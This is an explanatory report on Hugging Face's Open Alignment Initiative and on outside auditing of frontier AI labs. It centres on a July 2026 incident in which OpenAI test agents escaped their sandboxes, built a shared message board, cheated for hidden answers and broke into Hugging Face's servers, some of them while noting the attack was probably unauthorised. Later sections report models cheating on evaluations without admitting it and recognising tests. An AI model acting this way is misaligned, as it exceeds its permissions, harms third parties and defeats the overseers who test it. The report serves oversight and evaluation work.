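# Hugging Face's Open Alignment Initiative and the outside auditing of frontier AI labs

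## Hugging Face, the frontier labs and the break-in of July 2026

The Open Alignment Initiative is a project of the AI company Hugging Face to evaluate, from outside, the companies that train the most capable AI models. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's co-founder and chief executive, announced it in September 2026. Two months earlier, AI agents being tested at one of those companies, OpenAI, had broken into Hugging Face's servers.

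Hugging Face runs a platform where people publish and download AI models and the datasets used to train and test them. Three French entrepreneurs living in New York founded the company in 2016 and named it after an emoji (Forlini, *Hugging Face goes from a ‘scrappy’ startup named after an emoji*, 2026). The platform has since become the standard place to share models. In September 2026 the chip maker NVIDIA, which had just agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, counted more than 18 million users, 3 million models, 500,000 datasets and 1 million applications on the platform. More than 200,000 companies use it.

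The platform mainly hosts models with open weights. A model's weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. When a developer publishes them, anyone can download the model, run it on their own machines, and study or alter it. A closed model stays on its developer's servers, and customers use it through an app or an API, which lets their own software send inputs and receive outputs. Open weights worry many people who work on AI safety. Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, gives their two main reasons: users can sometimes remove a model's guardrails, and nobody can trace or destroy every copy of a model that turns out to be dangerous.

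### Labs, alignment and audits

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Alignment is the degree to which a model pursues what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is watching. An alignment evaluation tests how a model tends to behave, for example whether it deceives people or exceeds its permissions, while a capability evaluation tests what it can do.

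OpenAI's work on the July incident includes both a capability test and an alignment test. The capability test, ExploitGym, measures hacking skill through 898 tasks in which an AI agent (a model that acts on its own through software tools, over many steps) has to exploit a flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden answer. After the incident, OpenAI built the alignment test around the same tasks to measure how prone a model is to compromise the surrounding infrastructure while it works on them. A model could do well on the first test and badly on the second. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that this propensity can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the software and standing instructions of the public ChatGPT product. An alignment result therefore describes a model in a particular setup, and readers need to know which setup was tested.

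External evaluation is the testing of a lab's models or practices by people the lab does not employ. An audit is an external evaluation that checks the lab against a stated standard and reports a conclusion others can rely on. A researcher who probes a chatbot over a weekend and publishes what went wrong has done an external evaluation but not an audit.

### The break-in

In early July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never meant to release. It ran them without the filters that normally stop them from attempting high-risk hacking, because it wanted to measure the most they could do. The agents were supposed to work in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers with no direct internet access) and mostly without contact with one another.

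That isolation had been failing for weeks. According to OpenAI's August account, an agent in a training run left a note for other agents on a shared internal system on 12 May, and an agent reached the internet on 26 May. An internal team saw some of this in late May, but the people who dealt with an outage of the shared system on 4 July did not learn its significance. The agents' activity had caused the outage. OpenAI rebuilt the system, which wiped out the agents' improvised message board, and resumed its tests, but the agents had a new board by 8 July.

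Between 10 and 13 July, agents looking for answers to the test used leaked credentials and previously unknown software flaws to break into Hugging Face's production servers. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. Most of the agents had already obtained the hidden answer by cheating. But they had read the public paper on ExploitGym and inferred that the grader would also check whether they had exploited the intended flaw, so they kept looking for a proper solution. OpenAI's internal grader made no such check, and the extra effort added nothing to their scores.

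Some agents read the board, judged the activity unethical and declined to join. Others wrote in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised and went ahead anyway. The episode therefore concerns alignment as well as computer security, though it is less clear how much it reveals about alignment training. Buck Shlegeris, quoted in the Astral Codex Ten post *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, suspected that OpenAI had given some of the models involved no alignment training. If so, their conduct is not evidence that such training fails.

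Hugging Face was the first to detect the intrusion. Its monitoring system uses a language model to separate real security signals from daily noise, and a cluster of those signals revealed the attack. The company shut the intruder out, rebuilt the affected machines, contacted law enforcement and published an account on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials, but no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets on its platform. The company had determined that an autonomous system of AI agents carried out the attack, but it did not know whose system it was or which model it used.

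On 19 July, OpenAI's security monitoring flagged unusual activity on the internal network, where the agents had by then gained control of a research cluster. The next day, its investigators connected this with Hugging Face's disclosure, and on 21 July the company went public. OpenAI (2026) wrote in that first statement that its security team had discovered the activity internally, which is true of the 19 July alert but leaves out the order of events. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, drew on a talk that OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference in August. According to that talk, OpenAI learned that it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so.

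So Hugging Face knew about the attack before OpenAI, whose models were carrying it out. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says that OpenAI was unaware of the attack for a week and that its monitoring was inadequate. OpenAI hardly disputes this. It had a system for monitoring its models' written reasoning but did not run it on these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

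### Why Hugging Face turned to a Chinese model

Hugging Face had to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events to find out what the intruder had done. It first sent the log to frontier models through commercial APIs, but the providers' safety guardrails blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the guardrails could not distinguish an incident responder from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese lab Z.ai, on its own infrastructure. The team used it to reconstruct the timeline, map the credentials the intruder had touched and separate real damage from decoys. This took hours, while such work usually takes days. Running the model internally also kept the attack data, including the stolen credentials, within the company.

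Hugging Face wrote that defenders should have a capable model vetted and ready to run on their own machines before they need it, and that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures" on hosted models. Delangue was blunter when he told CBS, "We defended ourselves with an open model," a remark quoted in The Next Web's *American models broke into Hugging Face*.

Some accounts exaggerated the open model's role. Perrigo, for one, says Hugging Face detected the intrusion only thanks to the Chinese model, GLM-5.2. According to the company's disclosure, its monitoring system detected the intrusion and GLM-5.2 read the logs later. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, objected to the exaggeration at the time. He pointed out that the open model went through a transcript after the fact and did not identify the culprit, and that Hugging Face has a commercial interest in any story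 that makes open weights look good. Both points are fair, but he goes too far when he writes that the agents got everything they wanted and then simply left, since OpenAI credited Hugging Face in its 21 July statement with detecting and stopping them.

A narrower claim still holds, that a defender needed a model that would read attack code and the available closed models refused. But whether a closed model refuses depends partly on who has permission to use it. Within days OpenAI had admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme, which lets approved defenders use its models for security work. A closed model can therefore serve a defender if the lab agrees, but the defender still has to ask for access and send its data to someone else's servers.

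### What Delangue asked for, and what OpenAI gave

In his first public comment about OpenAI, which the company printed in its own disclosure, Delangue thanked it for its collaboration and added that AI safety would not be solved "by any single company working in secret". ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* (2026) reports that four days later, on 25 July, he wrote on X that he had met OpenAI's executives and asked them for several things. Two of these requests drew most of the attention.

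He wanted OpenAI to publish the agents' execution traces, the step-by-step records of what each agent read, wrote and did, "so the entire research community can study what happened". He also wanted OpenAI to commit $100 million worth of computing power for the Hugging Face community to build cyber defences. TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026) stresses that he asked for no cash and brought no lawsuit.

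The compute Delangue requested would go to the community around Hugging Face's own platform, and Alexander, who supported both of his requests, took this one as a reminder that Delangue was more than a random victim. The traces would be useful to anyone. TechSpot notes that some security researchers blamed human error, saying OpenAI had failed to isolate a test environment properly. If they are right, an industry-wide response looks less necessary. Delangue himself has spoken of engineering mistakes. But outsiders would need a full record of what the agents did, rather than a lab's summary, to judge how much of the fault lay in the setup and how much in the models' tendencies. Publishing live passwords and working exploits would be reckless. eWeek's *Hugging Face Seeks OpenAI Agent Traces and $100M* suggests removing them first, since researchers could study the agents' behaviour without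 them.

Delangue and others pressed OpenAI for details. In Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026), a spokesperson said the company would publish its technical findings "for everyone" once it had finished a review with outside advisers. OpenAI had agreed to neither the traces nor the compute by 27 July, according to Constantin's *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (2026).

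For a month the fullest account of the break-in came from Hugging Face, the victim. On 28 July it published a technical timeline that the programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, called extremely detailed. The timeline ran to 23 pages, and Fortune (2026) compared it with the seven bullet points that OpenAI added to its own web page that day. The comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI, which had contributed to Hugging Face's document.

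OpenAI published its full account, the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), on 26 August. The report runs past thirty pages. The blog post summarising it quotes selected lines from the agents' reasoning and their message board, but doesn't mention releasing the complete traces or the $100 million. The same day, the evaluator METR (2026) published an independent investigation, conducted with Redwood Research and partly redacted. According to Willison's summary, the investigation counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board and 700 in the attack.

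OpenAI continued to answer questions by pointing to these publications. When Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, sent his own questions, the company referred him to its conference talk, its blog post and the outside assessments, according to a follow-up letter from his office. Delangue, meanwhile, had gone from making requests to wanting a law. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that he would require companies to publish agent traces showing what their engineers had asked for and what the agents then did. As of August, the last documented position, OpenAI had provided a report, excerpts and access to its models, but had not publicly agreed to hand over the full traces or the compute. Whether that changed between then and December 2026 is not established.

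### The Open Secure AI Alliance

The rest of the industry reacted within days, mostly by defending open weights. The US government was already considering restrictions on Chinese open models, and an attack by rogue AI agents could easily have strengthened the case for them. On Friday 24 July, a group of companies including Nvidia and Microsoft published an open letter in favour of open weights. The following Monday, Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance with 37 founding members, including Hugging Face.

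The alliance exists to build and share open tools for cyber defence. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* argues that defenders need models they can inspect, adapt and run themselves. Its main example is the Hugging Face break-in, where closed tools blocked the forensic work and an open model did it. The announcement acknowledges that people can misuse open models, says that the world needs closed ones too, and asks regulators to treat open models and security tools as "defensive assets, not liabilities". Members contribute software, which in Hugging Face's case is Safetensors, a file format for storing weights that prevents a downloaded model from running hidden code. The announcement also calls for investment in shared evaluation frameworks, but for defending systems rather than examining the labs that build them.

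Most of the American frontier labs stayed out. The Next Web's *A Chinese model saved Hugging Face* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon as absent at the launch, along with Z.ai, whose model had done the work that the alliance was celebrating. Amazon joined later, but the other five were still not members by October, when the alliance had more than a hundred.

The labs' absences do not closely match their views on open weights, though The Next Web may be right to attribute OpenAI's to reluctance to join a body that ships open tools. Meta signed the open letter, and OpenAI and Google added their names after it first appeared. Anthropic signed neither document. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a separate statement that he had never called for a ban on open weights and would not support one. He wanted governments to test every model above a certain level of capability before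 release, whether open or closed, and to use the results to determine whether open models carry more risk. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia had all supported joint security work before, by backing the Coalition for Secure AI, an earlier industry group whose launch SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and others launch AI cybersecurity consortium* (2024) describes.

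## What the Open Alignment Initiative is

Little public information exists about the Open Alignment Initiative. Delangue announced it in September, but the exact day is unclear, so the announcement may have come before or after Nvidia said on 3 September that it was buying Hugging Face (Yildirim, *Nvidia CEO Says Hugging Face Will 'Remain an Open Platform'*, 2026). The purchase had not gone through by mid-November, so Nvidia did not yet own the initiative. Inside the Suits' *NVIDIA buys Hugging Face* (2026), which tracks Nvidia's promises about the deal, gives the first half of 2027 as the expected completion date.

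It is also unclear who runs the initiative, who pays for it, which labs and models it will cover, what it will test and how it will publish its results. It is unclear, too, whether any lab has agreed to take part or whether the initiative had tested anything by early December 2026. Delangue may have answered some of these questions in public, so the gaps are not evidence that he has no plan.

How much the labs' agreement matters depends on what access the initiative wants, which is also an open question. Outside access is what any customer has. An evaluator sends inputs to a model and reads its outputs, usually without needing a special arrangement. Inside access, which only the lab can grant, covers things the lab does not publish, such as weights, training checkpoints (copies of a model saved partway through training), internal logs, documents and staff. The execution traces that Delangue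 requested from OpenAI in July would have required inside access. But that request concerned one incident and came before he announced the initiative, so it does not establish the initiative's policy.

Hugging Face already had an evaluation team, whose page, *OpenEvals*, describes an effort to "cut through the hype of releases" with reproducible comparisons. The team built lighteval, a software suite for running benchmarks, wrote a guidebook on evaluation and helps other people set up public leaderboards. For its own Open LLM Leaderboard, it evaluated more than 11,000 models from 2023 onwards and published the results as open datasets. From June 2024 the leaderboard used six benchmarks, which covered following instructions, multi-step reasoning, graduate-level science, mathematics and general knowledge. The team had archived the leaderboard by June 2026.

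That is a lot of experience in testing models publicly and at scale, but most of it doesn't apply to evaluating the alignment of frontier labs' models. The six benchmarks measure capability, not alignment, and the leaderboard ranked open models, whereas the frontier labs keep most of their strongest models closed. Evaluating those models for alignment would require new tests and another way to access them. It is unclear whether the evaluation team has any part in the initiative.

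Going by its stated purpose, the initiative does external evaluation. It is too early to call it an audit programme, because there is no sign yet of a standard it would check the labs against. It is uncertain whether Hugging Face itself uses the word "evaluation" or "audit".

The initiative is meant to evaluate the frontier labs. It is easy to confuse with the Open Secure AI Alliance, the Nvidia-led group for open cyber defence tools. Hugging Face also has a separate partnership on the safety of open models with Base Labs and Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally.

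## The case for evaluating labs from outside and in the open

Delangue made his case for openness to the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026, at a meeting on AI convened by France. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic also spoke. "The biggest risk is not powerful AI, it's asymmetry of powerful AI," Delangue told the council, as Stanciuc reports in *Clément Delangue tells UN Security Council open-source AI helps defenders* (2026). He meant that attackers may have more access to AI than defenders, and that a handful of companies and countries have far more than anyone else.

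Outside evaluation could narrow the gap between a few companies and everyone else. Delangue was worried about that gap before his company disclosed the break-in on 16 July. On 12 July, Begeek's *Pourquoi l'IA open source devient le vrai bras de fer du moment* (2026) paraphrased him as warning of trouble if AI became the playground of four or five giants. In August, according to Stan's *Hugging Face CEO* (2026), he complained that American labs were building in silos. By then, Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from Hugging Face.

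### From concentrated power to open evaluation

Much of the speech was about cyber defence, particularly the closed models that had refused to help his team. Those refusals are an argument for open models rather than for open evaluation. A defender might need a model on its own machines even if every lab tested its products perfectly.

Delangue told the council that Hugging Face was the first company to publicly disclose an attack by autonomous agents, although similar incidents had happened inside frontier labs months earlier. OpenAI has since confirmed that its agents played a part in an earlier incident involving RubyGems, which distributes code packages for the Ruby programming language. While the council was meeting, Australia's prime minister told reporters that an OpenAI agent had got into a government website in June, according to Reuters' *AI Leaders Warn UN of Security Risks as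 Systems Grow More Powerful* (2026). Delangue proposed global standards for monitoring and disclosing incidents, including a duty to share full agent traces.

Goodtech's *« Le danger, c'est l'asymétrie »* (2026), a French account warmly supportive of Delangue, presents the speech as ruling out closed "black boxes" for vital infrastructure. The case for outside evaluation doesn't require so strong a claim, because outsiders can test a closed system.

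Put as premises and a conclusion, with the implied steps filled in, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. A few companies hold the most capable AI systems, and those systems affect people who have no say in how the companies build them.
2. The same companies do most of the testing of those systems and choose which results to publish.
3. They gain from good results, and even a scrupulous team overlooks some of its own mistakes.
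4. Outsiders can catch such mistakes reliably only if they can run tests themselves and see exactly how earlier testers ran theirs.
5. So people outside the labs should evaluate these systems, and they should publish enough for anyone else to repeat the work.

Hardly anyone at the council meeting disputed the first premise. Altman said that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone", and Amodei said that no company or nation could manage the technology by itself. But Altman wanted governments and democratic processes to shape those decisions, while Delangue wants the public to be able to check the labs directly. Someone could accept Altman's view and still think that a few trusted inspectors would be enough.

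In support of the second premise, *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* objects that AI companies run and report internal evaluations that the wider community cannot access. Choosing what to publish can distort results even when nobody lies. Singh, Nan and colleagues, in a paper discussed in MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, counted 27 private model variants that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4. If a company tests many variants and publishes only the best score, that score tends to be too high, because part of the difference between variants is luck.

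The same essay also says that every other high-stakes industry has taken measurement away from the companies being measured. This is an overstatement, since drug companies run many of the trials of their own products and regulators then review the data. That precedent is at least as good an argument for making companies hand over their data as for making them let outsiders do the testing.

The conclusion also combines two demands, outside testing and openness, that can be met separately. A government institute can test a model from outside and keep everything confidential, and a lab can publish the code and outputs of tests it ran on its own models. The labs' conflict of interest is a reason for outside testing. Openness is needed so that others can check the work of whoever did the testing, including outside evaluators. Delangue wants both, but most of the serious objections are to openness.

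### How an open evaluation works

Suppose an evaluator wants to know how often a model exceeds its permissions when it works on someone's files. The evaluator first publishes the tasks and a definition of exceeding permission. It then publishes the code, including the scaffold (the software that lets the model use tools and work over many steps) and the grader (often another language model). It also has to publish the settings, which include the exact version of the model, the wording of its instructions, the number of attempts and the token budget (how much text the model may process, measured in word fragments called tokens). Finally, it publishes the raw outputs, which are the transcript and grade of every attempt.

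A second team can now run the same code with the same settings. Language model outputs usually involve some randomness, so the two teams should expect similar but not identical rates. If the rates differ by more than chance would explain, the teams can compare settings and transcripts to find where the runs diverged.

Governments have started to document this practice. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) covers the work from designing the protocol and writing the code to tracking results and debugging. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the same series, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada asks evaluators to report enough for others to understand a result and decide whether to trust it.

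All this detail is necessary because scores depend heavily on how the evaluator ran the test. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* uses the example of GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions on which many labs report scores. Evaluators run different versions of it, implement it differently, and choose different prompts and sampling parameters (the settings that control how random a model's answers are). On tests of agents, the scaffold also has a huge effect on scores, especially for weaker models. But Epoch AI found that the biggest source of error was bugs and instability in the company APIs that evaluators usually use to reach a model, and that newly released models were affected most.

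Results also depend on the token budget. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, tested models on a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks. When it raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance rose by up to 59%, and it was still rising at the highest budget. OpenAI, which cites that result, found that GPT-5.5 did better on long hacking tasks when the scaffold condensed earlier work to keep the relevant parts in context. An evaluator who left that feature out would have underestimated the model. Two honest teams could therefore publish quite different scores for the same model on the same test, and a reader who saw only the scores couldn't tell why.

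These findings are mostly about capability, but there is no reason to expect alignment tests to give steadier results. In OpenAI's own test of how readily models attack surrounding systems, results differed a hundredfold between setups, which suggests that alignment tests may be even less steady.

### The work of EvalEval and the UK AI Security Institute

The EvalEval Coalition, which Hugging Face hosts with the University of Edinburgh and the research group EleutherAI, works on evaluating evaluations. On 22 September, the day before Delangue's speech, *How UK AISI and EvalEval Are Making Benchmark Results Reproducible* (Ghosh, 2026) presented the coalition's work with the British institute.

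In February 2026, the EvalEval Coalition launched Every Eval Ever, a project to gather evaluation results from labs and outsiders in a common format, because results are scattered across papers, leaderboards, blog posts and software logs in different formats. The coalition describes the project as a complement to Community Evals, which Hugging Face launched the same month. In Community Evals, a model's page stores its scores, a benchmark's page displays a leaderboard, and anyone can submit a result for others to review. According to Hugging Face's *Community Evals* (2026), a verified badge marks results that can be reproduced.

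Another EvalEval project, Evaluation Cards, displays the collected results. When a lab and an outsider have both tested a model on the same benchmark, the card shows their scores side by side. It also lists what each evaluator left out. The EvalEval Coalition writes, "Silence about a safety benchmark is itself information." Readers can trace any summary figure to the individual records behind it. The project doesn't need a lab's permission because it uses results that labs and outsiders have already published, but it does need outside results to set beside the lab's own.

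UK AISI built Inspect, an open toolkit for running evaluations, and in June 2026 it released more of the software behind its own tests. Even with shared tools, reproducing results is laborious. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository*, a 2025 paper on the upkeep of a public collection of Inspect evaluations, found that poor documentation of the original methods made published results hard to reproduce.

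Rerunning safety tests may become much cheaper. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed the answers of 192 language models to eight safety benchmarks, using statistical methods that relate each question to the underlying traits it measures. For several of the benchmarks, about ten well-chosen questions were enough to estimate the full score, which cut the cost by 97–99%. The same methods can detect that a company has changed the model behind its API. A team repeating a test on an open-weight model can download the same file the first team used, but with a closed model it would otherwise have to take the company's word that the model is the same.

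A result can be reproducible and still be wrong, though. If a model finds a way to cheat on a task, it may cheat again in the rerun, and the two scores will agree. UK AISI reports that every model it tested for cheating attempted it, and that the models didn't reliably admit to it when asked. This is the best argument for publishing raw outputs along with scores. UK AISI's *Transect* (2026) is an open tool that turns a long agent transcript into a report that a reviewer can follow and check. Transcripts don't fully solve the problem, because the models often cheated without mentioning it in their written reasoning, but a reviewer can still use them to check what the model did, which isn't possible with scores alone.

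A test may not measure what its name suggests. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language-model benchmarks, recommends that benchmark builders define what they want to measure and justify the claim that the test measures it. Publishing a test helps because critics can read the questions. Ghosh (2026) writes in *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation* that evaluations are harder for others to scrutinise and build on when their methods, code and data stay private.

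### Tests that leak

Openness is the main virtue of open evaluation, but it can also make scores less reliable. Labs train models on text from the internet, so if an evaluator posts its questions and answers there, the next model may be trained on them. Its score will then partly reflect memory, a problem researchers call contamination.

Xu and colleagues examined 31 language models on mathematical reasoning and found "substantial instances" of benchmark data in training. A January 2026 paper by Schaeffer, Kazdan, Abbasi and others found that performance improves with such contamination. In *ReproBAIT*, Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to rebuild biological AI tools from limited descriptions, without internet access. Two of the three tools were already public, and the team found moderate evidence that agents were partly remembering what they had seen in training.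 The amount of apparent recall varied between agents, so contamination can distort rankings as well as raise scores.

The damage could be worse for alignment tests, because a model that has read about a test may recognise it and adjust its behaviour. OpenAI's agents did this in July, when the public paper on ExploitGym led them to keep looking for a proper solution.

The usual remedy is a private test set, where the evaluator publishes its method and some sample questions but withholds the rest. MLCommons, an industry group that develops benchmarks, runs its AILuminate safety test this way, with reserve prompts that can replace older ones as they become less useful. Outsiders then have to trust the evaluator about the questions they can't see. The evaluator can reduce the need for trust by publishing each batch of questions when it retires them, so that critics can check old results while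 new questions stay private. This seems to me a modest concession for Delangue's side.

 Anyone can still check everything in the end, only later.

### Findings that are dangerous to publish

Publishing some results could help people do harm. A transcript in which a model explains a step towards a weapon is evidence about the model, but it also gives readers that explanation. Leaving out the worst details may not be enough. In the ReproBAIT tests, Muthupandiyan and colleagues found that agents could rebuild some of the tools quite well from partial descriptions, and advised developers to be more cautious about what they release.

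Labs also want time to fix a flaw before it becomes public. Computer security has long used delayed disclosure for this. The person who finds a flaw reports it privately, sets a deadline, often 90 days, and publishes when the deadline passes or the company has fixed the flaw. Hugging Face followed the same order in July, securing its servers before it published its account.

The convention fits AI models imperfectly. A company can patch a software bug, but a tendency to deceive may need retraining, which may only hide it. Nobody can recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. The deadline also has to bind the lab, because a lab that could extend it indefinitely could suppress the findings. Labs' control over what evaluators publish is already disputed.

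When a finding should never be fully public, an evaluator can publish the conclusion and method and let a second qualified team examine the rest. The public can't check everything, but someone other than the lab and the first evaluator still does.

### Testing a closed model without revealing the test

If an evaluator sends private questions through a lab's API, the lab can read them. The evaluator could avoid this by running the model on its own machines, but labs almost never share their weights. In August 2026, Andrew Trask of OpenMined, an organisation that builds privacy software, and his co-authors reported a workaround that they called a double-blind evaluation.

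The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) evaluated Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite using reserve prompts from AILuminate that nobody had used before. Google kept the model's weights hidden from AVERI, which kept its prompts hidden from Google. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate evaluation with its own private prompts, designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

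Both sides put their secrets into a secure enclave, a part of a computer whose memory is encrypted so that even the machine's operator cannot read it. According to MINT Research, Google and AVERI first agree on the code the enclave will run and who will receive the result. The hardware then produces an attestation, a signed statement of what code is loaded. The encrypted weights and prompts go in only after that. The model answers the prompts inside the enclave, and in this run AVERI alone decrypted and graded the answers.

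Parts of the code are also secret. Google does not want to show how it runs its models, and an evaluator may not want to show how it grades them. OpenMined's solution lets each side black out sections of its code, but restricts those sections to a list of approved operations, none of which can reach the network. AVERI can then approve the sections it can't read, because they can't send the prompts out.

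The pilot did not fully achieve this. Rewriting all of Google's code to fit the restrictions was too much work, so AVERI knowingly accepted some proprietary parts that it could neither inspect nor restrict. Outsiders also can't rebuild the enclave's operating system to confirm that it matches Google's description, and Google's own services sign and verify the attestation. AVERI therefore still had to trust Google about the enclave, which was meant to make that trust unnecessary. This objection would be much weaker if a lab rented its enclave from an unrelated company.

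The pilot was also limited in scale. Flash-Lite was the fastest and cheapest model in its family and fitted on a single chip. The team names encrypted clusters of many chips as the next step. Still, the pilot went well beyond OpenMined's 2024 demonstration with Anthropic and UK AISI, which used the much older GPT-2 and five rows of test data. The team puts the computing overhead below 5%, citing Nvidia's measurements. Most of the expense came from legal agreements and code review.

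AVERI gave Google a confidential report, and the partners published no safety score for the model. The pilot kept the test from leaking, but the public learned nothing about how Gemini behaves. The technology didn't require the results to be confidential. The parties decide beforehand who receives them, and they could agree to publish the score, the grading method and the rate of each kind of failure while keeping the prompts secret.

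## The objection that an Nvidia-owned evaluator is not independent

Outsiders can check an evaluator's work if it publishes its methods and results, but they may still worry about who it answers to. The Open Alignment Initiative may soon answer to Nvidia, which sells chips to the frontier labs.

An auditor is independent if it has no ties of money, ownership or control that could change what it tests, finds or publishes. An auditor with such ties may still do honest work. If Nvidia completes its purchase and the initiative stays inside Hugging Face, the initiative will not be independent in this sense. The objection will then be correct by definition, but it does not establish which findings the ties might distort, or in which direction.

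### The deal

On 3 September, Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, of which about $11.9 billion is cash for stockholders and up to $1 billion is equity to retain employees. That breakdown comes from secwatch.observer's *NVIDIA to acquire Hugging Face for ~$11.9B; close expected H1 2027* (2026), a machine-written summary of Nvidia's filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The purchase had not closed by 4 December, when EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reported that it still needed clearance from regulators.

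The price is about 86 times Hugging Face's annualised revenue of $150 million, according to *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn* (Stanciuc, 2026). Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for its latest quarter, so the price equals about ten days of Nvidia's revenue, and Hugging Face's annual revenue equals about three hours of it. Nvidia is therefore unlikely to be buying the company for its earnings. It presumably expects Hugging Face to help the rest of its business, and an evaluation programme that embarrassed Nvidia's customers might not help.

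Even before the sale closes, Hugging Face's shareholders have a reason not to upset Nvidia, because they receive their $11.9 billion only if the sale goes through. The employees' equity is presumably Nvidia stock, so the people running the evaluations could end up with a personal interest in Nvidia's share price. The talks began a few weeks before the deal was announced, according to CNBC reporting cited in SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia confirms $12.9B acquisition of AI hosting platform Hugging Face* (2026). So whichever day in September Delangue announced the initiative, he was already negotiating to sell, or had agreed to sell, to the labs' chip supplier.

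### Who has objected

It is unclear who has publicly questioned the initiative's independence. The few critics on record were writing about the purchase.

The British technology site The Register thought Nvidia's acquisition of Hugging Face might be the AI merger most deserving of regulators' scrutiny so far, according to *英伟达129亿美元收购Hugging Face，交易预计2027年完成* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网. The Register compared Nvidia to a carmaker that buys both the main fuel distributor and the main school for mechanics. The article adds that Nvidia could quietly tilt the market in its favour, for instance through subsidised computing power or better documentation for its own products. It also asks whether Hugging Face, which has a reputation as the Switzerland of AI, can stay neutral under Nvidia.

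These critics worry about competition between chip makers. The worry about evaluation is similar, but the bias would be harder to spot. AMD's customers would notice within hours if Hugging Face dropped support for AMD's chips, while outsiders might never know if it decided not to run a test that would embarrass one of Nvidia's customers.

Hugging Face has always had investors with interests in AI. Nvidia was already one of them, and SiliconANGLE reports that its competitors AMD, Intel and Qualcomm were among the backers of Hugging Face's last funding round. But a sole owner can steer a company more easily than an investor that shares ownership with its competitors, because those competitors would object.

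### Nvidia's interests in the findings

Nvidia's largest interest is in selling chips. Its data centre business, which supplies the hardware that trains and runs AI models, brought in $107.6 billion in the latest quarter, or 93% of its revenue. That figure includes sales to cloud companies and many other buyers besides the labs. A finding that led a lab to delay a model, or a government to limit training, could cost Nvidia sales, so Nvidia has a reason to favour leniency. It has less reason to be lenient with Google, which trains its models largely on chips of its own design, because Nvidia would lose less if an evaluation slowed Google down.

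Nvidia also owns shares in some of the labs, including OpenAI and Anthropic. It spent $58.1 billion on other companies' stock in the nine months to 25 October, nearly 12 times as much as a year earlier, according to Osmonbekov's *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies’ stock in 9 months* (2026). Its holdings were worth $109.7 billion at the end of that period, including $65.5 billion mainly in private companies, as webindia123's *NVIDIA's investments in other companies surge to USD 109.7 billion, revenue doubles* (2026) reports. These totals aren't broken down by lab, and the current size of Nvidia's stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic is not established.

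Nvidia's shareholdings also give it a reason to favour leniency, but only towards the labs it partly owns. Bad news about their competitors could raise the value of its stakes in those labs. James Kisner, an analyst at Water Tower Research, told Osmonbekov that Nvidia is "double exposed", since a slump in AI spending would reduce both its chip sales and the value of its investments. Nvidia has also guaranteed $118 billion of credit, most of it for a single data centre project in Ohio. Its chip business still matters more than its shareholdings, which are worth about one quarter's revenue from its data centre business.

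Nvidia also has interests that conflict with those of the labs. It publishes its own AI models and says it contributes more open models and data to Hugging Face than anyone else, including more than 500 models. When a closed model does badly in an evaluation, customers have a reason to try an open one, perhaps Nvidia's. Nvidia would also prefer lenient treatment for its own models. The easiest way to get it would be to never have them tested, and an initiative aimed at frontier labs could leave them out without having to explain why.

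Nvidia campaigns for open weights too. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, led the July 2026 open letter that 25 companies initially signed. Nvidia has a financial reason to campaign as well as a principled one. According to the secwatch.observer summary, its filing about the purchase added a warning to investors that government restrictions on open models could affect the platform. Huang has said that open models already drive half of Nvidia's business, but he was defending the purchase at the time, so the figure deserves some caution. If it is roughly right, Nvidia has about as much at stake in open models as in closed ones.

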